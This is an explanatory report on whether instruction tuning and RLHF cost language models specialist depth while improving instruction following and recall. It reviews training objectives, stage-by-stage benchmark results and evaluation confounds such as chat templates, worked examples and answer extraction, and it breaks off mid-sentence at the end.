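# Do instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback trade specialist depth for instruction following and recall?

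## What instruction tuning and RLHF do to a pretrained model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Two common forms of post-training are instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which it generates answers and learns to produce ones that people would rate highly.

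Post-training makes models much more useful. It may make them better at following instructions and recalling facts but reduce their depth in fields such as medicine, law or mathematics. Testing this requires knowing what each stage of training optimises and what the test scores measure.

### One model through three stages

OpenAI's InstructGPT is old but still a clear example of post-training, because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the data sizes and the objective for each stage.

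The starting point was GPT-3, a network with 175 billion weights that OpenAI had pretrained on a broad sample of internet text. Pretraining raises the probability the model assigns to each token of that text, given the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which stores a great deal of knowledge but continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

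Instruction tuning produces that change. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the example answer, $T$ is its length in tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before that one. The model's weights are $\theta$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns with those weights. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to every token of the example answer. As Lambert notes, this is the pretraining loss, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to produce answers rather than prompts.

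The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss measures how closely a model matches one particular answer, not how good the model's own answer is. Ouyang and colleagues trained their model for 16 passes through the data, even though its loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first, because human ratings of its answers kept improving.

RLHF then replaces imitation with scoring. Contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its own weights. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. In the last step the language model wrote its own answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a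 reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

$D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, first over prompts and then over the model's own answers. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, now regarded as a distribution over whole answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model from which this stage began, here the instruction-tuned one. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the first distribution has moved from the second: it is zero when they agree and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.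 Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging that price. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. (InstructGPT's full objective also had a term for continued practice on pretraining text.)

Contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the full-size GPT-3. The contractors were judging whole answers to customers' requests, and a pharmacology examiner might have ranked the models differently.

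### Later methods and current practice

RLHF takes a lot of computation because it needs a separate reward model and fresh answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs neither. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one, each relative to the starting model. In theory, it has the same optimum as the RLHF objective above, with the same $\beta$.

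RL with verifiable rewards replaces human preferences with a program that checks whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests, and rewards the model accordingly. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the advantage is that developers no longer need a learned reward model whose noise could overwhelm the training signal. The method suits mathematics and programming but is of little use where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one.

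Developers now combine these methods. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes pretraining on 25 trillion tokens, instruction tuning on more than 18 million examples, RL with verifiable rewards, RLHF, and then more RL with verifiable rewards. If the finished model is better at mathematics than its base, the improvement may come entirely from stages other than RLHF.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence that went through a "mid-training" stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens between the two phases. That stage already includes instruction-following data and records of AI agents at work, formatted as chats. In this report, "base model" means the model after pretraining and any mid-training, but before post-training. A recent base model may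 therefore already have been trained on an assistant's answers.

### What the scores measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and a model's benchmark profile is its set of scores across many benchmarks. The profile matters here because a model's average can rise while individual scores fall. Lambert mentions a small open model, OLMoE Instruct, whose average rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little besides the post-training. Despite this large gain, some individual skills may have gotten worse.

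Models with similar knowledge scores can differ sharply in how well they follow instructions. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that NVIDIA's model trails a Qwen3 model of similar size by 2.6 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, and by less than half a point on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. But it leads by 20.5 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The two models also differ in their pretraining, so we cannot conclude from these scores alone that post-training caused the gap.

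Three parts of the profile matter most for the suspected tradeoff:

- Domain depth is accuracy on specialist knowledge and reasoning within one field. A medical item might describe a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who starts the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and ask what will happen to the patient's clotting time. (It lengthens, because the antibiotic slows the breakdown of warfarin.) The model needs the fact and also has to apply it to the case.
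- Instruction following is doing what the prompt asks, including any limits it sets on form. Ouyang and colleagues give the example "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." A grader can check this by counting paragraphs, and an answer full of errors can pass.
- Recall is answering factual questions from the weights alone, with no search engine or documents. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) offers "Who was the US president in 1995?" as a simple example of the form, and its recall test keeps to facts that Wikipedia supports, so that the model has probably met them in pretraining.

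A typical test of recall in this sense is *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a set of 1,000 short questions. Graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, as *Thomson* (2026) explains, so a model's score depends on its tendency to guess as well as the facts it has learned. In information retrieval, recall is a different measure, the share of relevant documents that a search finds.

An alignment tax is a drop in a model's ability on some task caused by training it to be helpful, honest or harmless. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when they found that RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public language tests.

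### Four possible findings

Suppose a model scores 70% on a medical exam before post-training and 60% after it. Training may have erased some of the ability from the weights, so that no prompt can recover it. Alternatively, the model may still have the ability but show it less readily, giving a short, cautious reply where it used to work through the case. A better prompt or a little further training would then restore the old score. Or the model's medical ability might be unchanged, and only the test conditions differ. The drop is part of a tradeoff only if other scores rose and the same training caused both changes. A tradeoff can occur with any of these three explanations, because it doesn't explain how training lowered the medical score.

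Even careful reports can test a model under different conditions before and after post-training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* gives MMLU-Pro scores of 65.05 for the base model and 78.30 for the finished one. But NVIDIA tested the base model after showing it five worked examples, and ran most of the finished model's tests in different evaluation software, so the 13-point difference combines the effects of training and testing. The form of an answer can also mislead. When Lambert gave a large base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with unrelated web text. A post-trained model gave the same name in two tidy sentences. Both gave the correct name, but a strict automatic grader might well pass only one.

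How quickly a model recovers an ability is one clue to whether training destroyed that ability or only hid it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that developers trained on 35 billion tokens to extend its inputs to a million tokens. After they trained it on software engineering with shorter inputs, it scored 33.5 on a test at the million-token length. Training on another 9 billion tokens raised the score to 81.0. This was mid-training, not RLHF, but the recovery took about a quarter as much data as the original extension, which suggests that much of the skill had survived.

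### Why a tradeoff could arise

Two features of post-training could produce a tradeoff. The first is that training is finite and all skills share the same weights. Each update fits the weights to the current examples, and the loss does not penalize the decline of a skill that those examples don't use. Even among the skills they do use, giving one more weight in the loss leaves less for the others. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports an example from instruction tuning. NVIDIA's developers first averaged the loss over all answer tokens, so one answer of 10,000 tokens counted as much as a hundred answers of 100 tokens each. The model became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output. A second stage, which gave every conversation equal weight, restored its performance on those tasks.

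The same competition occurs in reinforcement learning. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, training on one kind of task at a time often caused losses on other benchmarks that the developers could not reverse, while training on all the tasks together steadily improved results on all benchmarks. If that holds generally, finite training can cause a tradeoff but doesn't have to, and much depends on the mixture of examples.

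The other feature is the reward for answers that please raters. A reward model reflects what its raters noticed and valued. InstructGPT's raters agreed about 73% of the time. When the criteria conflicted, they put helpfulness first while producing training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions. Few of the raters' comparisons can have depended on a fine point of pharmacology. A rater who cannot check such a point may well choose the answer that reads better.

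The mathematics shows what could follow. Rafailov and colleagues derive the ideal solution of the RLHF objective, a model $\pi^*$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt $x$, their result implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}$$

The odds between the two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by a factor that depends only on the gap in reward and on $\beta$. On this account, RLHF reweights answers that the starting model could already give. For example, a model might answer the warfarin question precisely but drily 60% of the time and in a friendly but vague way 40% of the time. If the reward model scores the friendly answer one point higher, that answer's share rises to 52% with $\beta = 2$ and to 83% with $\beta = 0.5$. In the second case, a test that takes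 only the most likely answer would record a failure, although the model still gives the precise answer in about one sample out of six. Real training only approximates this calculation, but it shows how a preference for pleasing answers can make a model less likely to express knowledge it still has.

By the same formula, RLHF brings out specialist knowledge when raters reward precision. This fits what Lambert calls the elicitation theory of post-training, in which the base model holds most of the potential and later training draws it out. He expects the theory to fit light post-training best. He estimates that post-training used only about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, and the share has been growing since. As developers add more post-training, it becomes less safe to assume that the base model's knowledge stays unchanged.

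## Separating post-training from pretraining data and model size

Two models usually differ in pretraining text, size and training compute, as well as in post-training. A comparison that ignores the first three can appear to show a tradeoff that doesn't exist.

Suppose there are two families of models, A and B, each with a base model and an instruction-tuned version. Their scores on a specialist exam (all invented) are:

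| Family | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| B | 45 | 46 | +1 |

Tuning lowered A's score from 60 to 58 and raised B's from 45 to 46. Someone who compares A's base model with B's tuned model may conclude that instruction tuning lowers specialist knowledge by 14 points. B's tuned model will probably also follow instructions better than A's base model, so the results will look like a tradeoff. Comparing B's base model with A's tuned model would instead suggest that tuning adds 13 points.

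A simple equation shows where the 14 points come from. Let $S_{f,b}(t)$ be the score of family $f$ on benchmark $b$, with $t=0$ for the base model and $t=1$ for the tuned one:

$$S_{f,b}(t) = \alpha_{f,b} + \delta_{f,b}\,t + \varepsilon$$

The family-and-benchmark effect $\alpha_{f,b}$ is what the family scores before post-training, so it contains everything due to pretraining data, size and architecture. The post-training effect is $\delta_{f,b}$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that varies from one test run to the next. Leaving out the noise, the mismatched comparison gives

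$$S_{B,b}(1) - S_{A,b}(0) = (\alpha_{B,b} - \alpha_{A,b}) + \delta_{B,b} = -15 + 1 = -14$$

Nearly all of the apparent loss is the gap between the two base models. Within one family, the subtraction is

$$S_{f,b}(1) - S_{f,b}(0) = \delta_{f,b}$$

The family effect cancels, and it cancels even if nobody outside the company knows what the pretraining data was.

### What the subtraction leaves in

Subtracting one score from another does not cancel the noise in them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports how much scores varied when 14 models were each run three times with nothing changed. The standard deviation between runs averaged about 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.9 on IFEval (instruction following), but only about 0.2 on both MMLU, a broad academic exam, and PopQA, a test of factual recall. The difference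 between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 2.1 points for GPQA. If the invented exam were as noisy as GPQA, family A's loss of 2 points could easily be chance.

The effect of post-training also depends on the model family, because the same training can affect different base models differently. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that more pretraining always improved the base version of OLMo-1B, a small open model. After instruction tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3 trillion version on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers. Its overall performance fell to about the level of a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion. *Amuro and Char* (2024) had already found that the effect of fine-tuning can vary with the amount of pretraining before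 it. A within-family difference therefore measures the effect of one recipe on one base model, and may not hold for another model or even for the same model with more pretraining.

### Ranking the designs

Researchers have compared models in four main ways. From least to most informative, they are:

1. Comparing different models. Every difference in pretraining stays in the result, as when NVIDIA compared Nemotron 3 Nano with a Qwen3 model.
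2. Comparing the base and tuned versions of one model. This removes the family effect, provided that both versions get the same prompts and graders. But it lumps all of post-training together, so a loss from instruction tuning and a gain from reinforcement learning may cancel out.
3. Scoring an open pipeline after every stage. This shows when each score moved. However, each stage usually brings new data as well as a new method, and it acts on whatever the previous stage produced.
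4. Training one checkpoint in several ways. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Since all the runs start from identical weights, only the later training (and chance) can make their results differ.

Most published numbers come from the first two designs. The other two are rarer because they require access to intermediate models, and the last also requires paying for training runs done only for comparison.

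### Open pipelines, stage by stage

The Allen Institute has published scores after each stage for two sets of models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then DPO on synthetic preference data, then RL with verifiable rewards. Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, went through the same three stages, but its developers also did the pretraining. They later extended its RL stage from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

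| Test | Tülu 3 70B: SFT → DPO → RL | Olmo 3 Think 32B: SFT → DPO → RL → longer RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 → 96.2 |
| MMLU (academic exam) | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 → 86.4 |
| GPQA (hard science) | not reported by stage | 55.7 → 57.6 → 58.1 → 56.7 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 |
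| IFEval (instruction following) | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 → 93.8 |

Neither model got worse at mathematics or general academic knowledge after SFT. Olmo's GPQA scores change by no more than noise would explain. Ettinger and colleagues report two scores for the same finished model, 56.7 in one table and 57.5 in another.

Olmo's recall and instruction following traded off against each other. DPO raised PopQA by 3.9 points and lowered IFEval by 3.3. RL then lowered PopQA by 5.1 and raised IFEval by 8.4, and the longer run moved both a little further in the same directions. PopQA barely varies between runs, so these changes are probably real. They don't fit the suspected tradeoff, in which recall and instruction following rise together at the expense of specialist depth. Meanwhile, the model's score on AIME 2025, a much harder mathematics test than MATH, rose from 66.2 to 78.1.

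Scores after each stage also show changes that a single before-and-after comparison would miss. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion weights, lost 3.5 points on MATH during DPO and then gained 7.4 during RL, a net gain of 3.9 points over its SFT score. The clearest losses in Tülu 3 were in safety, where the average score on six tests fell by 6.1 points for the 70B model and 7.6 for the 8B model between SFT and the end of training.

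The effect of DPO on recall depends on the preference data, the starting model and possibly whether the model reasons before answering. DPO lowered the PopQA score by 2.3 points in the 70B Tülu 3 model, left it unchanged in the 8B model and raised it in Olmo.

These results have two larger weaknesses. First, the stage-by-stage tables begin after SFT, so they omit the step from base model to instruction-tuned model, which matters most here. Second, Ettinger and colleagues report MMLU scores of 76.2 for the 32B base model and 85.3 after SFT, but the 9-point difference is not a clean estimate of $\delta$ because they used a separate test suite for base models and the SFT model could reason at length before answering.

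The other weakness is that the developers chose their recipes by looking at these scores. Lambert and colleagues adjusted their SFT data to improve target skills without hurting others much, and the tests they used to guide development included MATH, MMLU, PopQA and IFEval. The small losses therefore reflect what careful developers can achieve, and post-training without that care may do more damage.

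### One checkpoint, several kinds of training

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, controlled both pretraining and post-training. They trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From these checkpoints they started separate runs:

- RL directly on the checkpoint
- SFT with one worked solution per problem
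- SFT with all the available solutions, about 23 per problem
- RL after either kind of SFT

All the runs drew on the same collection of mathematics problems. The RL runs used verifiable rewards, plus a small reward for the right format, and included no worked solutions. The researchers continued each run until its results levelled off, so no method could look worse merely because its training had stopped early.

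Both kinds of SFT lowered scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct RL left them about unchanged. The runs started from the same weights, so neither pretraining data nor model size can explain the difference.

RL clearly improved the mathematics scores, so a weak effect can't explain why it did no harm. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RL raised the share of correct first answers from about 2% to about 18% at a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens on, direct RL beat SFT with one solution per problem and matched the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL. SFT did better when the model could learn from all 23 solutions, and SFT followed by RL then gave the most correct first answers.

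Direct RL also increased pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers was correct. RL after SFT raised first-answer accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. The effect of an RL stage therefore depends on the training before it, and a table of successive stages cannot show this dependence by itself.

#### Data against size

On the harder MATH problems, direct RL lagged behind the usual SFT followed by RL. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies, each requiring a new pretraining run. They enlarged the model from 1 billion to 4 billion weights while keeping the same 50 billion tokens, and separately added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, while keeping the model at 1 billion weights.

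The larger model scored higher both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the small one. The extra mathematics data made the gain from RL substantially larger, and direct RL now matched SFT on MATH. In the equation, size raised $\alpha$ and the added data raised $\delta$. Someone comparing only the finished models could have credited the larger one's higher score to its post-training.

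The data experiment is harder to interpret because the extra tokens both increased the total amount of pretraining by a fifth and changed its content. About 1.1 billion of them were worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so part of the larger gain may come from practice on that kind of problem.

*EvoLM* (2025) also reports that models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, each pretrained on 80 billion tokens, performed about equally well after post-training, with the smaller one slightly ahead. The larger model was clearly better only after much longer pretraining.

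#### How far the result extends

The 4-to-8-point loss came after SFT on mathematics alone, so it doesn't show how much ordinary instruction tuning would lower scores. The instruction data for Tülu 3, for example, also covered conversation, code, science, safety and many languages. A model trained only on mathematics has more opportunity to lose other skills. Bansal and colleagues also trained models by averaging an SFT update with an RL update at every step, and these models kept their general scores. Learning from worked solutions therefore need not cause the loss, although these models gave fewer correct first answers than those trained with direct RL or SFT alone.

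We also can't learn much about RLHF from the results, because the rewards did not use human preferences. The experiment compared the usual recipes for SFT and RL, so it did not isolate the effect of their objectives. The SFT runs used a learning rate (the size of each update) 40 times that of the RL runs, and the RL runs had a small KL penalty.

The models were small, and about 20% of their original pretraining data was mathematics, more than in a typical web-based mix. For checkpoints pretrained on fewer than 10 billion tokens, RL results depended on the random seed. Some runs failed to improve, and the researchers reported the successful ones. This affects the claim that RL works very early in pretraining more than the finding about general skills.

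### Base models that have already seen instructions

Even in an experiment this controlled, the model had seen instruction data before post-training, because the pretraining mix included FLAN, a large collection of language tasks written as instructions with answers. This is now common. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that the technical reports for Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo mention instruction data in pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some documents to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose the pretraining mixture partly by benchmark performance, which can favour test-like text even if no one adds it on purpose.

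Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's mid-training twice on 100 billion tokens, once with instruction data and reasoning examples in the mix and once without them. Before any post-training, the version trained with them scored higher on every group of base-model tests. It averaged 50.7, compared with 48.8 for the other version, and scored 48.7 in mathematics, compared with 43.1.

This changes what a within-family difference measures and can even reverse its sign. Suppose post-training causes a model to lose medical knowledge, which lowers its exam score by 4 points, but also teaches it to handle exam questions, which raises the score by 10. The net change is a gain of 6 points. In a second family, pretraining had already taught most of that exam skill, so post-training adds only 2 points for it. The same loss of knowledge then leaves the score 2 points lower. A researcher comparing the two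 families might think that only the second had lost medical knowledge.

The measured effect of post-training also depends on which checkpoint is used as the baseline. After ordinary pretraining, the 32B Olmo 3 model averaged 48.4 on a group of mathematics tests. Mid-training raised this to 69.7, and training on longer inputs then lowered it to 61.4. Researchers who used the mid-trained checkpoint as the baseline would wrongly attribute the 8-point loss from training on longer inputs to post-training.

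The format of the instruction data can also distort a base model's score. In smaller trials for Olmo 3, the mid-training data included the special markers that separate chat turns. The models then produced these markers during tests, and the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answers. When ordinary text replaced the markers, the score was 46.02. The developers removed the markers and the chat template from the mid-training data.

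### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders usually can't find out how much training on exam-style material a base model got in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed giving every model the same large amount of this training before the test, so that earlier differences stop mattering. The method is now called train-before-test.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. At equal compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for three passes on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards there was no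 significant gap on either test. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, often rising from chance level.

Fine-tuning only some of the older models also created the gap, giving them an advantage much like that of the newer ones. Further training for both groups removed the gap.

Part of the MMLU gap reflected the test's format more than knowledge. In the usual version, the model picks a letter from four options. When the researchers instead checked which answer text the model considered most likely, newer models no longer had a significant lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, there was no gap in the usual form, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. So a rise in MMLU scores after post-training may partly reflect a better grasp of multiple-choice tests.

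The adjustment also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models, whose pretraining data probably contained few test-like examples, did no better than guessing. After it, all three families followed nearly the same trend. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. Among the 36 instruction-tuned and chat models tested, the gap between old and new was smaller to begin with, and it also disappeared after equal practice.

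The practice has to match the test. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten answer options compared with MMLU's four, fine-tuning closed only 19% of the gap, and on the hardest MATH problems it closed 33%. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options per question, the gap remaining after fine-tuning was no longer significant. Fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of several models until the researchers reduced the learning rate.

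#### Practice by reinforcement learning

Suitable practice questions are hard to find in many specialist fields. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, replaced the fine-tuning with two short rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. In the second, it answers each benchmark question many times and is rewarded when its answer matches its majority answer. This round does not use the correct answers.

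They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other groups had trained further to reason. In published results, those versions led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After every model had the same practice, the lead nearly vanished. A Llama model with 3 billion weights had reported MATH500 scores of 0.6 before RL training and 50.0 after it. After practice, the two versions scored 40.5 and 46.3. Only a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a much stronger reasoning model, kept its advantage.

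Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The numbers are consistent with this, but some of the 27 points may come from differences in test settings, since the original scores were taken from different papers. More importantly, the practice was reinforcement learning on mathematics, much like the training under study, so it may have taught the base model some of what the other versions had already learned. The safer conclusion is that a short round of RL can close most of the gap.

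The same problem arises when the tuned model scores lower. If further training restores its score, we don't know whether the skill was still in the weights or the model relearned it.

The reinforcement learning version has some practical advantages. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples, its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. With their reinforcement learning method, changing the single practice question moved the score by less than a point. The method used about 6.6 times the compute of running GSM8K on a small model, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning. It is a poor fit for writing code, because correct programs can differ and a majority vote gives little information about which ones work.

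They also tried the method on MIMIC-CDM, a test in which a model reads a patient's history, examination findings and test results and names the disease. Gemma-3-1B, a small general model, rose from 21.9% to 42.3%. MedGemma, a 4-billion-weight model already specialised for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached about the accuracy of human doctors. The method used no medical textbooks and only one case with a known diagnosis, so much of the earlier shortfall was probably unfamiliarity with the task. That one case was essential. Without it, majority voting rewarded a small Qwen model for matching its own most common answer, and the model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers.

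## How prompts, sampling and graders change the comparison

The base and tuned versions of a model have the same size and pretraining, but they work best with different inputs and produce different kinds of answers. Test conditions that suit one version can lower the other's score by 30 points or more, which is larger than most plausible effects of post-training.

### Worked examples in the prompt

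A base model may respond to a bare question with more questions, and worked examples in the prompt indicate that an answer should come next. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a wide range of language tasks. The base version scored close to chance without examples. When it was given examples, its scores varied across tasks much like those of the instruction-tuned versions, which solved no task that the base version could not.

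A prompt without examples usually favours the tuned version, and adding examples helps the base version more than the tuned one. Bigoulaeva and colleagues consider a direct comparison of scores unfair even when the prompt includes examples, because a few examples can't make up for the many related tasks in the tuning data. They compared the pattern of scores across tasks instead.

Some researchers leave base models out altogether. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) covers only tuned models because base models repeated themselves or ignored instructions in early trials. Its finding that prompts can work better without examples may not apply to base models.

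### Chat templates

A chat template wraps a question in fixed text and special markers that separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. Tuned models are trained with their template, so using it usually favours them. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several pairs with and without the official template on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The models always gave their single most likely answer.

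| Model | No template: base / tuned | Chat template: base / tuned | Tuned version's lead, each at its best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 / 72.8 | 40.0 / 72.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 / 83.6 | 50.6 / 82.2 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 / 58.4 | 37.6 / 64.2 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8 / 62.6 | 67.2 / 63.2 | −7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.0 / 74.0 | 73.4 / 68.2 | 0.0 |

The base version of Qwen3-4B leads the tuned version by 9.6 points without the template but trails it by 26.6 points with the template. The Qwen3 results also depend on a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, which may have cut off some of the tuned models' answers because these models can reason at length.

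Base models also differ in which template suits them, so no single template is neutral. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions more often inside a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 base models answered every question when given no template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 on MATH500 with the bare question, 61.6 with four worked examples, 50.6 with Qwen's own template and 0.0 with the template DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make the bare question the prompt closest to that data.

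The best template for a single base model can change from test to test. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) reports that a Qwen chat template worked best overall for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a multilingual version of MATH500. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) also describes significant template effects in the larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

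A prompt can also score well because it triggers recall of memorised text. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it wrote the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama base model. It could not complete any problem in a newer set of 100. On that set, the general Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 9% without the template and 8% with it, so the large template effect disappeared. Scores that low leave little room for an effect to appear, but some of the base model's advantage with bare questions may come from test problems in its training data.

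### Answer probabilities or written answers

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can score a model by the option it assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. This probably favours the base version, which then doesn't need to follow a format or stop at the right point. A tuned model may assign most of its probability to the opening words of a sentence rather than to the options.

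Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) show in *Flaw or Artifact?* how far scoring by option probability can understate a tuned model's accuracy. They gave Gemma-2, a tuned model with 9 billion weights, a school science test called ARC-Challenge under 12 differently worded prompts. When they scored the model by the probability it assigned to each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25%, about chance, to 90%. When another language model judged its written answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. People who graded a sample of the answers largely agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues didn't test base models, so their results don't measure how much probability scoring favours the base version.

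### Finding the answer in the text

Written answers create the opposite problem, because software that looks for a number in a box or after the word "Answer" favours the tuned version, which is more likely to put it there. A base model can give the right answer and get no credit. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, reports that tuned versions matched or beat their base versions in every family tested, and that some task scores rose from zero. The base models may have scored zero because they lacked the relevant knowledge or because they never answered in a usable form.

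*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, reviews seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and finds similar problems. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than other published tests did. In several cases the trained model scored below a properly tested starting model. Better answer extraction, recommended sampling settings and worked examples could produce gains that the papers had credited to training.

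A reader objected that a better test might raise the trained models' scores by just as much. The reviewers agreed that someone should retest every model under the same conditions, but they knew of no released weights for the trained models. Their review shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but not that the true gains are zero.

### Several attempts at each question

A model's most likely answer may hide a better one. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, introduced a way to find it that requires no examples or further training. Their method takes the $k$ most probable first tokens, usually 10, and lets the model complete an answer from each one by always choosing the most likely next token. It then selects the answer about which the model is most confident, measured by

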